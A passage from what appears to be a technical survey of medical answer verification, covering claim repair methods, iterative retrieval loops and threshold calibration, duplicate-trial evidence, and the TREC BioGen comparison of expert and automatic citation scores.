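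| Answers judged hallucinatory by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| By Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| By Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges found fewer hallucinatory answers after every kind of repair, and all three ranked deletion best and rewriting worst. But deletion reduced the share of hallucinatory answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen and by only 4 according to Gemma. The judge that measured the largest improvement is the same model as the verifier, as one would expect if the verifier removes claims that this particular model tends to reject.

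Rewriting, the gentlest method, still deleted more than half of the claims that the verifier flagged. Of the 3,014 flagged claims, the system deleted 1,642, rewrote 913 and replaced 459 with source text.

The judges' agreement on the order is weaker evidence than it looks because they flag too many clean answers. Of the 176 answers that people had marked as clean, Qwen also marked 25.6% as clean, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. A judge that flags a lot of sound text will flag longer answers more often, and answer length increases in the same order, from deletion to rewriting. Rewriting may well leave more errors than deletion, but the differences in length could produce much the same results even if it didn't.

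The human labels support the same conclusion. At a threshold of 0.50, the verifier missed 171 bad claims among those with a known position. Even if each were in a different answer, fewer than one in five answers would still contain a known error after deletion. The judges put the share between 54% and 95%. Claims without a known position and errors that the annotators missed may account for some of the gap, but the judges' tendency to flag clean answers probably explains a good part of it.

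### What repair does to clean answers

The system edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers, largely because the verifier wrongly flagged 27% of good claims and the answers averaged nearly nine claims each. If those mistakes were independent, more than 90% of clean answers would have at least one false flag.

On average, deletion left 74.6% of a clean answer's text, substitution 87.2% and rewriting 90.0%. Gentler repairs therefore do less damage to clean answers, at least by length. This matters more as drafts improve, since clean answers become more common. Some of the edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but the study's data don't show which edits did this and which spoiled a sound answer.

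The percentages also leave out the answers that the detector passed, including 203 with marked hallucinations, which the repair step never touched. The judges gave a single yes or no for each whole answer, so a repair that removed four errors out of five earned no credit. The study compared the repair methods only at a threshold of 0.50, so it doesn't show whether rewriting would save some of the good claims that deletion loses at a stricter threshold.

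Most importantly, Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or fluent, and no person rated them. They acknowledge this and decline to recommend any of the three methods. Clinicians would need to review both the flags and the corrected text to judge whether a repaired medical answer is still worth reading, because a rewritten dose or warning can do harm even when it passes the verifier.

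## Experiments that enlarge the evidence pool

A verifier may flag a true claim only because the search missed the paper that supports it. Some systems therefore search again before deciding and add what they find to the evidence pool. This can keep true claims from being flagged, but it also makes false claims more likely to match a passage that seems to support them.

### How the loop runs

In the tonsil answer, the claim that most studies find a link between enlargement and malocclusion had an invented score of 0.42. Suppose the pool holds only the two papers that the answer cites for it. A typical loop would go like this:

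1. The verifier judges whether the passages are enough to decide the claim. Two studies can't establish what most studies find, so they are not enough.
2. It names the gap, which here is a review of all the studies.
3. It writes a new query, such as "systematic review tonsil enlargement malocclusion".
4. The search program runs the query, and the system merges the new passages into the pool and drops duplicates.
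5. The verifier checks the claim again.
6. The loop stops when the verifier reaches a verdict, when it hits a limit on the number of rounds, or when new searches bring back the same material.

### When to stop searching

*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced i-MedRAG, an early medical system that enlarges the evidence pool over a fixed number of rounds without checking whether the evidence is sufficient. In each round, a model writes several queries, and an ordinary RAG system answers each one from medical textbooks and a clinical reference. The model sees the earlier queries and answers when it writes the next ones. The pool therefore consists of short written answers instead of passages, so a mistake in one answer can mislead every later round.

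One exam question describes a man with bladder cancer whose hearing has worsened since chemotherapy, and asks how the drug works without naming it. A single search found nothing useful. i-MedRAG ran queries on the drug's mechanism, then on side effects, then on which drug causes hearing loss. These identified cisplatin, and a fourth query found that it cross-links DNA, the correct answer.

Compared with ordinary RAG, i-MedRAG raised accuracy on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, from 66.5% to 73.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 66.6% to 69.7% for GPT-3.5. Both models gained only about 0.4 points on MMLU-Med, whose questions are mostly simpler. Accuracy there levelled off or started to fall after one or two rounds. Computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, and the best number of rounds differed between models and exams, so it is hard to choose in advance.

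In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the verifier either gives a verdict on the claim or writes another search query at each step, depending on its confidence. The system adds each search's results to the evidence already found, and the verifier must give a verdict after a set number of searches. The verifier tended to repeat its own queries even when the prompt said not to, so the team also stopped the loop after two very similar queries or results in a row. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut the search cost on 631 general claims from $0.44 to $0.29 with almost no change in accuracy.

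Forcing the verifier to search at least twice nearly doubled the search cost, and F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.84 on true claims and from 0.67 to 0.64 on false ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that most claims were easy and that extra results added noise. On three other datasets totaling 559 claims, FIRE with GPT-4o-mini cost $0.34, compared with $3.36 for SAFE, which always runs a fixed number of searches. FIRE's F1 on false claims was higher than SAFE's on two of the datasets and lower on the third.

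Much of FIRE's saving came from skipping searches, because its verifier may decide from memory. A medical system meant to check claims against the literature can't do the same, since readers can't inspect the model's memory as evidence. It could still use FIRE's rule for when to stop searching.

A second round of retrieval helps only if it finds better evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared a FIRE-style loop with a single search on two small samples. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on 63 real-world claims (a net gain of six claims) and fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on 55 climate claims (a net loss of two). With the correct evidence supplied, the same model reached 87.3% and 70.9%, respectively, so on the real-world claims the loop closed only about a fifth of the gap between a single search and correct evidence.

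### What the loop adds in medical systems

Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MedTrust-RAG*, built the gap analysis into a system for answering multiple-choice medical exam questions. The system searches PubMed abstracts, textbooks, a clinical reference and medical Wikipedia pages by keyword and by meaning, merges the rankings, and keeps the top 32 documents. The verifier then outputs either a chain of statements with citations or a judgment that the evidence is insufficient, with a description of what is missing. In the second case, the system adds the description to the query and searches again, for at most three rounds. According to the paper's formula, each new search replaces the previous documents, so the pool changes without necessarily growing. A second model answers the question from the verifier's statements.

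Average accuracy over three exams was 64.1% with Llama 3.1 8B and 72.6% with Qwen3 8B, 2.7 and 2.4 points above the best competing RAG method for each model. The loop accounts for only part of this improvement, because Ning and colleagues also trained the verifier. The averages below separate the two effects, and some of them are calculated from the results for each exam.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
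|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Untrained verifier, one search | 59.7% | 68.7% |
| Untrained verifier, up to three rounds | 60.6% | 70.0% |
| Trained verifier, one search | 62.0% | 71.3% |
| Trained verifier, up to three rounds | 64.1% | 72.6% |

The loop adds roughly one to two points with either verifier. Without the training, the loop only brings the system back to about the level of ordinary RAG, which needs no verifier. Removing the loop from the trained system lowered its score by 1.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the exam and the model. The largest loss was for Llama on MMLU-Med, where i-MedRAG's extra rounds had barely helped the same model. It is therefore hard to predict from these two studies which questions will benefit from more searching.

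The training used direct preference optimization, which shows a model a preferred and a rejected response and makes the preferred one more likely. GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses, and the team kept its cited reasoning only when it led a separate model to the right exam answer. They also kept justified statements that the evidence was insufficient. The rejected responses had four kinds of error:

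- *Faulty reasoning* draws a conclusion that the documents don't entail.
- *Missing answer* leaves out what the second model needs to answer correctly.
- *Over-refusal* declares the evidence insufficient when it is sufficient.
- *Misattribution* cites documents that resemble the right ones but don't support the statement.

Faulty reasoning on MedQA fell from 57.9% to 43.0% after training on more than 17,000 examples, and over-refusal on MedMCQA, the third exam, fell from 63.3% to 49.1%, but both rates remained high. Over-refusal matters particularly in a loop, because each needless refusal triggers an unnecessary search. The same NLI model helped build the training examples and measure the errors, so the verifier may partly have learned to score well under that model.

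If all three rounds fail, MedTrust-RAG answers from the model's memory. This makes sense in an exam, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. In a system that checks claims for patients, it would produce unsupported text whenever the search found no support. The exam scores also measure only whether the chosen option was right, not whether the statements behind it had support.

*VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025) tested a retrieval loop on free-text answers, which are closer to what the systems in question produce. A small retrieval model fetches ten passages and a larger one reorders them. A medical verifier with 8 billion parameters then adds the relevant passages to the pool and, if they don't suffice, writes a query for the missing evidence. The loop runs for up to three rounds. Qwen2.5-7B then drafts an answer from the pool alone, the verifier labels each claim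 as supported or unsupported, and Qwen2.5-7B revises the answer once if any claim lacks support.

The team entered VeReaFine in ClinIQLink, a 2025 shared task with 500 expert-written questions in its open-ended formats. They compared it with Qwen2.5-7B alone and with M1-32B, a much larger medical model. Each figure below is the 75th percentile of recall, so a quarter of the answers covered at least that share of the reference answer.

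| Question type | Qwen2.5-7B alone | VeReaFine | M1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.168 | 0.269 | 0.338 |
| Explain why a short answer is wrong | 0.358 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| Reason through several steps | 0.236 | 0.394 | 0.396 |
| Correct a chain of several steps | 0.387 | 0.475 | 0.387 |

VeReaFine improved on its writing model, Qwen2.5-7B, in every row and matched or beat the larger model in three of the four. But Qwen2.5-7B alone had no retrieval, so the improvement could come from the first search, the later searches, the verifier or the revision. Phasook and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare VeReaFine with plain RAG, because the task allowed only three submissions. The size comparison also makes VeReaFine look smaller than it is, since its four models have about 17 billion parameters in total.

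The paper argues that no round can lower an answer's factuality if the verifier's corrections never do harm on balance. That assumption is most of what needs to be proved. The final check also uses the pool that the same verifier selected, so it can't detect a passage that the verifier wrongly left out.

### Why a larger pool needs a new threshold

Suppose a system compares a claim with each passage separately and takes the highest score, as the similarity score $R(c)$ does. With $k$ passages, the support score is

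$$S_k=\max(s_1,s_2,\dots,s_k).$$

Adding a passage can raise this maximum but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, a larger pool can therefore only increase the number of claims that pass, good or bad.

To see how fast the bad ones increase, suppose that no passage really supports a claim, but that each has a chance $q$ of scoring above the threshold by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passage does so is

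$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

The table uses an illustrative $q$ of 1%. The last column gives the per-passage error rate that would hold the overall chance at 4.9%.

| Passages | Chance of false support | Error rate needed to stay at 4.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 200 |
| 32 | 27.5% | about 1 in 640 |
| 96 (three rounds of 32, all kept) | 61.9% | about 1 in 1,900 |

With the same verifier, a threshold that catches 95% of unsupported claims when there are five passages would catch only 72.5% when there are 32. To catch 95% again, the operator has to raise the threshold until only about one irrelevant passage in 640 passes it.

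The larger pool also lets more good claims pass, so the old threshold isn't always the worse choice. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 100 are bad, and moving from five passages to 32 raises the share of good claims kept from 70% to 85%. The system then keeps 135 more good claims and about 23 more bad ones, and the residual error rate rises from 0.8% to 3.5%. Under the cost rule, the change is worthwhile only if keeping a bad claim is less than about six times as bad as losing a good one.

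A loop that searches again only after a low score makes the problem worse. Unsupported claims fail the first check most often, so they end up with the largest evidence pools. The loop also stops at the first passage that gets a claim over the threshold, so it never looks for evidence against the claim.

The safest way to reset the threshold is to run the labelled answers through the same loop, with the same limits, and calibrate on the final scores. Rehman and Yeh did this when they applied conformal filtering after agentic search. A threshold calibrated on scores from a single search wouldn't have the same guarantee.

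Mohole and colleagues instead adjust VERIRAG's threshold with a formula. If $N$ is the number of papers available for a claim and $N_0$ a baseline number, they add

$$C\cdot\max\!\left(0,\frac{N}{N_0}-1\right)$$

to the threshold, where $C$ is a constant. Nothing changes until the pool exceeds the baseline, and then the threshold rises in a straight line. But VERIRAG's score adds up the papers on each side instead of taking a maximum, and neutral papers already lower it. A claim with many neutral papers therefore loses twice, through a lower score and a higher threshold.

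The right threshold for ending the search can also vary between datasets. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) found that the median score for whether a general question was answerable from the evidence differed by up to 0.352 across six datasets, so one fixed cutoff would end the search too early on some and too late on others. A calibration fitted on one dataset reduced the difference to 0.048. A shared cutoff is unlikely to work without similar medians, but similar medians don't guarantee that a score of 0.8 corresponds to the same accuracy on every dataset.

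### Where the calculation fails

The verifier's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because passages from one search tend to resemble each other and a wording that misleads the verifier once may do so again. If the verifier always erred on either all 32 passages or none, the chance of false support would stay at 1%. However the mistakes are related, that chance can't exceed 32%, the sum of the separate chances. A passage that closely matches the topic is also more likely to be mistaken for support than one about something else, so the first few results may account for most of the risk.

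The argument that scores only rise does not apply to verifiers that read all the passages together, as those in MedTrust-RAG and VeReaFine do. A new passage can lower the score by contradicting the claim or by distracting the verifier from the passage that supports it. Some systems also limit how much text the verifier reads, so a new passage can push out an old one.

A larger collection can produce more unwarranted verdicts. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter model up to eight passages per claim to read together. The passages came first from small stores of about 50, taken from evidence that human annotators had marked, and then from all of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages. The claims were general, and the annotators had labelled 65 of them "not enough information".

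With the small stores, the model labelled 49 of those 65 claims correctly. With all of Wikipedia it labelled 14 correctly, and nearly all the errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". On the 128 claims with evidence, it was right on 101 in both cases. A plausible explanation is that a huge collection nearly always contains eight passages that look relevant, so limiting the model to eight doesn't remove the effect of choosing them from a larger pool. The team didn't check whether some of the new verdicts had good evidence behind them, and a filter that passes only supported claims would still block those labelled "refuted". The result is consistent with the argument about pool size but doesn't provide a rate for medical claims.

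### Whether the search caused the error

Pavlíček and colleagues designed their study to find out which step causes each mistake. They separated four steps: retrieving passages, deciding whether to search again, judging the claim, and checking the verdict against a set of rules. They saved the passages at every stage for 293 claims, including 100 real-world claims with evidence from the web. The table covers the errors from a single search on the 228 claims with reference evidence.

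| What went wrong | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the collection, but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence retrieved, but not among the passages shown | 2 | 3 |
| All the evidence shown, but wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |

For the web claims in the full collections, "evidence" means any passage from each cited page, so some of the 20 wrong verdicts may be retrieval errors. Where a cited page was missing, other pages could have supported a verdict. As a rough guide, though, a better search of the same collection could help with about 31 of the 90 errors in the last column.

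Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points between the small stores and the full collections, and none of the three loops recovered more than a few points of that. One loop let the model ask for a missing fact, another planned a list of questions, and the third let the model use the search tools freely. This last loop made eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one, yet it found complete evidence for fewer claims than the single search. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower than the single search, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher.

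Many of the errors in the small stores came after the search. For 33 claims, the final verdict was wrongly "not enough information" even though the model had all the evidence. The model gave that verdict itself in 15 cases, and in the other 18 the rules overturned its verdict of supported or refuted. One rule required extra proof for claims that reported what somebody had said. The words "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because the program read "states" as a verb. That rule overturned ten verdicts, seven of them correct.

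A medical loop would respond to such a verdict by searching again, which costs money and can't repair a faulty rule. Saving the verdict before and after the rules are applied would be more useful. The study can't exclude a modest benefit from looping, because repeated runs sometimes gave different verdicts on identical input. It also used only one small model for the searches, and a stronger one might write better queries.

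### When PubMed abstracts distract the verifier

Retrieved passages can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested this on 1,752 biomedical and health claims from five sources. They gave models the claim alone, the claim with abstracts from a PubMed search, or the claim with the reference evidence. The figures are macro-F1 scores, which average F1 over supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims.

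| | Claim alone | With PubMed abstracts | With reference evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small biomedical classifiers | 0.547 | 0.386 | 0.692 |
| Language models giving only a label | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.648 |

Both kinds of model could use the right evidence, and improved greatly when they had it. The search was weaker. For claims whose source paper was known, the search put that paper in the top ten results only 22% of the time. For three of the classifiers, retrieval made a correct verdict wrong about 28% of the time and a wrong verdict correct 14% to 16% of the time.

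When the classifiers see only the claim, they must be relying on memory or on patterns in how the dataset's claims are worded, and neither would count as support in a claim-checking system. Some of the drop from 0.547 to 0.386 may therefore be the loss of correct answers that weren't based on evidence. The gap between scores with PubMed abstracts and scores with reference evidence is more relevant to these systems.

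To measure that gap, Deka and Singh compare the probability $p$ that a classifier gives to the correct label under each condition:

$$\frac{p_{\text{retrieved}}-p_{\text{claim alone}}}{p_{\text{reference}}-p_{\text{claim alone}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the search was as useful as the reference evidence, and a negative ratio means it did harm. The ratio is limited to between −1 and 1 and averaged over the claims that the reference evidence helped. The average was 0.68 on research questions from PubMedQA and 0.44 on SciFact's scientific claims, but −0.38 on PUBHEALTH, whose claims come largely from news and public-health reporting. An abstract on the same topic often doesn't settle such a claim.

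The classifiers' score rose to 0.567, slightly above their score with the claim alone, when PubMed was used only for the sources where it had helped. The researchers chose those sources from the test results, so a working system would probably gain less. Still, the pattern is a reason to choose a collection that suits the claim before running more rounds on the same one. PubMed suits the parents' question about tonsils, but a claim about what a health agency currently recommends probably needs the agency's own website.

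### Two papers from one trial

A larger pool can mislead even when every passage in it is relevant and accurate. One clinical trial often leads to several papers, and further searches are likely to find them. A second paper from the same trial may add useful detail, but it isn't an independent test of the claim.

In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna and colleagues tested whether verifiers' judgments reflect this distinction. They built 14 clinical cases, each with one claim, some initial evidence and several possible additions. In one case, the claim is that erenumab reduces migraine frequency, and the initial evidence is the main report of the STRIVE trial. The added paper is either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

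The team asked two questions in separate calls so that the answer to one couldn't influence the other. The first question showed both additions and asked which came from an independent study. The second showed the initial evidence with one addition and asked for an overall judgement, including whether the addition was independent corroboration. Three of the original cases isolated this contrast. GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten calls for each case, with the papers in either order. But when judging the evidence as a whole, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five calls for each case.

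It did not make this mistake with exact copies, which it treated as adding nothing. Removing duplicate passages from the pool wouldn't solve the problem, because the second paper has a different title, different text and often different outcomes.

In two later cases, the team included trial identifiers in the input and instructed the models to group the papers by trial before combining them. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four calls in five to none in both cases, and it still credited the independent trial every time. The smaller Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the error in every call even with the instruction, so anyone using this remedy would need to test it on their own verifier.

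The sample is very small, with three cases behind the main finding and two behind the remedy. Repeating a call shows that a model is consistent, but it doesn't add another clinical case. The researchers also chose the cases deliberately, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the error happens in practice. They measured the statement about corroboration, not whether the support score rose enough to cross a threshold.

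How much the error matters depends on how the system combines evidence. If the score is a maximum, a second paper counts only when it scores higher than the first. If the score adds papers up, as VERIRAG's does, the second paper can change the decision by itself. Take one supporting and one refuting paper, each with a weight of 0.8, and set $\lambda$ to 0.1 as before. The score is 0.5. A second paper from the supporting trial, with the same weight, raises it to

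$$\frac{1.6+0.1}{(1.6+0.1)+(0.8+0.1)}\approx 0.65,$$

so a claim that failed a threshold of 0.6 now passes, although the evidence is still one trial against one. VERIRAG's penalty for repetition would reduce the effect, but it measures similar wording and would miss much of the overlap between two differently written papers. Trial registration numbers are a more reliable link where papers report them, and a program could use them to group the pool before the verifier scores anything.

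## Expert judgement of cited answers in the TREC BioGen evaluations

In BioGen, experts read the answers and checked the papers they cite, whereas most of the scores so far came from exam keys, reference passages or other language models. BioGen is part of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2025 edition drew 87 runs from 15 teams, a run being one system's output for the full set of questions. In 24 runs, the system looked for papers that support or contradict ready-made answer sentences. In the other 63, it wrote cited answers to 30 questions based on requests from members of the public to the National Library of Medicine. These answers could cite any of about 26.8 million PubMed abstracts and had the same limits as the tonsil answer, at most 250 words in total and three citations per sentence.

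### How the experts scored an answer

Gupta and colleagues had the resources for experts to judge 30 of the early runs, including the organisers' own baseline. For 17 of these, the experts finished every question, sentence and citation. They followed the rules that Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, set out for the pilot year. An expert first decided whether the answer as a whole addressed the question at least partly, then gave each sentence one of four labels:

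- *Required.* A complete answer needs this statement.
- *Borderline.* The statement is relevant and perhaps good to know, but a complete answer doesn't need it.
- *Unnecessary.* The statement is general background, for example, or tells patients to see a doctor when they already have.
- *Inappropriate.* The statement could harm the patient.

The expert also labelled each cited paper as supporting, contradicting, neutral or not relevant. A paper counted as support only if at least one sentence in it backed the statement and no other sentence contradicted it. These labels give three citation measures:

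$$\text{citation coverage}=\frac{\text{sentences with at least one supporting citation}}{\text{all sentences}},$$

$$\text{citation support rate}=\frac{\text{supporting citations}}{\text{all citations}},\qquad \text{citation contradict rate}=\frac{\text{contradicting citations}}{\text{all citations}}.$$

Completeness is the share of clusters that an answer reaches, out of ten clusters of pooled sentences. The strict version counts only sentences that are both required and supported.

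The whole-answer test was easy to pass. Nine of the 17 runs had an acceptable answer to all 30 questions, and the lowest score was 80%. The sentence labels separated the systems better. Experts called between 12% and 36% of a run's sentences unnecessary, and at most about 4% inappropriate. A verifier that checks only for support would keep unnecessary sentences that had good citations.

### High support with low coverage

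A system can have a high support rate and low coverage if it gives few citations but most of them are sound. Suppose a seven-sentence answer gives one sound citation for each of four sentences and none for the rest. Its support rate is 100% and its coverage is 57%. If every sentence instead had one sound citation and two irrelevant ones, coverage would be 100% and the support rate 33%.

The table shows the experts' scores for six of the fully judged runs.

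| Run | Coverage | Support rate | Contradict rate | Strict completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Llama 8B | 73.8% | 92.4% | 3.5% | 29.0% |
| Amsterdam, Llama 70B | 87.6% | 79.0% | 2.0% | 28.0% |
| HLTCOE, GPT-5 as writer | 74.7% | 70.0% | 5.1% | 37.7% |
| HLTCOE, Llama 70B as writer | 66.3% | 63.8% | 6.5% | 24.7% |
| Udine, keyword search | 32.9% | 29.4% | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| Organisers' baseline | 38.4% | 45.0% | 6.5% | 14.0% |

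Amsterdam's smaller model had the highest support rate of all 17 runs, and its larger model had the highest coverage. NIST's *Proceedings* (2025) describes the Amsterdam entry as a comparison of small and large Llama models. Because different models wrote the answers, the two runs are not a strict and a lenient setting of one system. Their scores show that a run can lead on support without leading on coverage, but not how raising a threshold would affect either measure.

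Across all 17 runs, the two measures mostly rise together, with a correlation of about 0.92. One would expect this when systems differ in quality, since good retrieval and good writing improve both measures. For example, the two HLTCOE runs used the same search method and up to five rounds of research, according to NIST's *Runs*, a page of the teams' system descriptions. Llama 3.3 70B did all the work in one run, while GPT-5 wrote and shortened the final answer in the other. The GPT-5 run scored higher on coverage, support and completeness, and a stricter threshold on the Llama drafts could not have added the missing content.

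### How much of the needed content survives

No fully judged run scored above 37.7% on strict completeness. The clusters pool the content of every team's answers, while each answer is limited to 250 words. The clustering program also makes ten groups for every question, even if the question needs only four facts, so different wordings of one fact can end up in separate groups. The score therefore doesn't show that even the best answers lacked 62% of what a patient needed, and it is better for comparing systems than for judging any one of them.

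Completeness is also the only one of these measures that can show how much an answer loses when a verifier deletes content. If a perfect verifier removed every sentence without a supporting citation, coverage would rise to 100%, however little text remained. Strict completeness wouldn't change, because it never counted those sentences. Lenient completeness would fall if any of them were required, because it counts all required sentences whether or not they have support.

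The difference between the two versions is therefore a rough estimate of how much needed content a perfect evidence filter would delete. For HLTCOE's GPT-5 run, completeness falls from 45.0% to 37.7% when support is required. For Udine's keyword run, it falls from 29.3% to 8.3%, so the filter would delete most of the needed content in that run's answers. The estimate is rough because the program clusters the sentences separately for each version. One run from Dalhousie University scores slightly higher on the strict version (23% against 22%), which would be impossible with fixed clusters.

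The 2024 pilot allows a similar comparison within one team. Gupta and colleagues received 30 runs from five teams on 65 questions. The h2oloo team's most complete run reached 43.1% on strict completeness, with a support rate of 62.5%. Its run with the highest support rate, 80.0%, reached 34.3% on strict completeness. These two runs also came from different systems. The questions changed between the two years, so the lower figure in 2025 (37.7%, compared with 43.1% in 2024) doesn't show that performance declined.

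### Expert and automatic scores for the same answers

Expert judging is slow, so the organisers also had Llama 3.3 label every sentence-citation pair. The table compares the expert and Llama results for the same early runs.

| Run | Support, experts | Support, automatic | Coverage, experts | Coverage, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Llama 8B | 92.4% | 98.0% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| Amsterdam, Llama 70B | 79.0% | 98.2% | 87.6% | 98.8% |
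| GEHC | 51.7% | 94.4% | 50.1% | 73.6% |
| Organisers' baseline | 45.0% | 77.8% | 38.4% | 55.8% |
| Udine, keyword search | 29.4% | 77.2% | 32.9% | 75.6% |

The automatic support rate was higher than the experts' for all 17 runs, averaging 89% compared with 63%. For GEHC, the GE HealthCare team, about one in 18 citations fails to support its sentence by the automatic score, while nearly half fail by the experts' score.

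Differences in the scoring rules explain little of the gap in support. Both scores use the same formula. The automatic judge had no "not relevant" label, but this doesn't affect the support rate because neutral and irrelevant citations both count as unsupported. The experts also had a rule against papers that support a statement in one sentence and contradict it in another. They would have labelled such papers as contradicting, and only 1.3% of GEHC's citations got that label, so the rule accounts for at most 1.3 of the 43 points. Most of the gap must come from citations that Llama accepted and the experts considered neutral or irrelevant. Some of the experts' labels may be wrong, and Gupta and colleagues don't report how often two experts agreed.

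Coverage is harder to compare. The organisers describe it as a measure of required and borderline sentences, but their formula divides by all sentences. If the experts' count of supported sentences left out the unnecessary ones, that could explain about 21 points of the 23-point difference between GEHC's two coverage scores.

The automatic judge is much better at ranking systems. Ranking the 17 runs by the judge's support rates and by the experts' gives a rank correlation of about 0.90. But the judge compresses the differences at the top, so Amsterdam's two runs look tied when the experts put them 13 points apart. Wang, Tan and colleagues also report that the automatic scores in *MedCite*, their framework for adding and grading medical citations, correlate well with annotators' judgements. A high correlation is enough for choosing between systems but not for setting a threshold, because a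 filter calibrated on Llama's labels would be as lenient as Llama is.

Automatic completeness is even less reliable. Gupta and colleagues write that it aligned with the experts' recall, but the Dalhousie run with the highest automatic completeness of the 17 (88.7%) had the lowest expert score for required content (22%). Automatic completeness is the share of the answer that the judge considers required, so an answer of only three sentences can score 100% if all three are necessary, whereas the experts' measure is the share of the pooled required content that the answer contains.

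GEHC's own paper, *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026), reports 98.8% citation coverage and no contradicting citations, but both figures come from the automatic judge and describe a later run than the one the experts assessed. The scores in the paper's table for the "human-assessed subset" are also automatic. For the run they assessed, the experts found 50.1% coverage and a few contradicting citations.

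### The SourceCheckup audit of chatbots' references

An earlier project, SourceCheckup, audited the references that commercial chatbots give for medical answers. Its program writes medical questions and checks whether the cited sources support the chatbot's statements. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* that the models had significant limitations, and doctors' independent assessments supported the result. According to *Generating Medical Errors*, a Stanford HAI article about the project, retrieval improved performance but did not solve the problem. The article gives the example of an error caused by failing to distinguish types of defibrillator, which matters because newer biphasic devices use lower currents.

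The chatbots made more errors on questions from lay people. All of BioGen's 2025 questions came from non-clinicians, and 25 of the 65 questions in its pilot year came from SourceCheckup's collection. The scores are still not directly comparable, because the chatbots could cite web pages, while the BioGen systems could cite only PubMed abstracts.

SourceCheckup's automatic judge seems to have agreed more closely with doctors than BioGen's did with its experts. In the 2024 preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time on whether a source was relevant. Two judges who disagree on 12% of cases can differ by at most 12 points in the support rate they report. By the same reasoning, the 43-point gap for GEHC means that Llama and the experts disagreed on at least 43% of its citations. The sources and instructions were different, so this doesn't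 prove that GPT-4 is the better judge, but it does show that a good agreement figure from one project can't validate the automatic scores in another.

### Checking and rewriting in the Dalhousie pipeline

Among the 2025 entries, those from Dalhousie University are especially close to the systems in question, because some of them searched repeatedly and had a separate model check the draft. Arora, Jaiswal and colleagues, in *Dal@TREC25*, describe the fullest version, which works as follows:

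1. A keyword search fetches 5,000 abstracts, and five narrower queries fetch up to 1,000 each by meaning. The system merges and re-ranks them, keeps the ten best abstracts, and takes the 30 most relevant sentences.
2. DeepSeek-R1, an open language model, judges whether these sentences are enough to answer the question. If not, it writes a new query for the missing information and adds the results to the evidence pool, for up to five rounds.
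3. DeepSeek-R1 writes an answer from the collected sentences.
4. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, checks each sentence of the answer against the papers it cites. If any sentence fails, the system writes the answer again with feedback on the failure, up to 20 times.

The last step makes the check stricter for good answers and more lenient for bad ones. If Mistral wrongly rejected 10% of sound sentences, and its mistakes were independent, a fully sound answer of eight sentences would pass on the first try only 43% of the time. If every rewrite contained an unsupported sentence with a 10% chance of getting past the checker, the chance that at least one got through in 20 independent attempts would be $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The feedback should improve later attempts, but a system that stops at the first answer that passes will also select for the checker's mistakes.

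The team submitted several versions, and the steps in each can be identified by matching the run names to NIST's descriptions. The experts gave the scores below.

| Run | Search rounds | Sentence check | Questions judged | Support rate | Coverage | Strict completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| afmmd | up to 5 | yes | 14 | 90.3% | 79.7% | 35.0% |
| afmmdn | up to 5 | no | 22 | 77.1% | 76.0% | 29.1% |
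| rrf_monot5-msmarco_deepseek-r1 | 1 | yes | 30 | 85.5% | 85.2% | 34.7% |
| rrf_monot5-msmarco_llama70b | 1 | yes | 30 | 73.8% | 78.7% | 23.0% |

Experts fully judged only the runs with a single search, so these scores can't be evidence for the search loop. The most relevant comparison is between afmmd and afmmdn, which have the same design except for the sentence check. With the check, the support rate was 13 points higher, the contradict rate was 1.2% instead of 6.2%, and completeness was higher. These figures suggest that checking improves support without reducing completeness. But the experts judged 14 questions for one run and 22 for the other, and easier questions could produce the same pattern.

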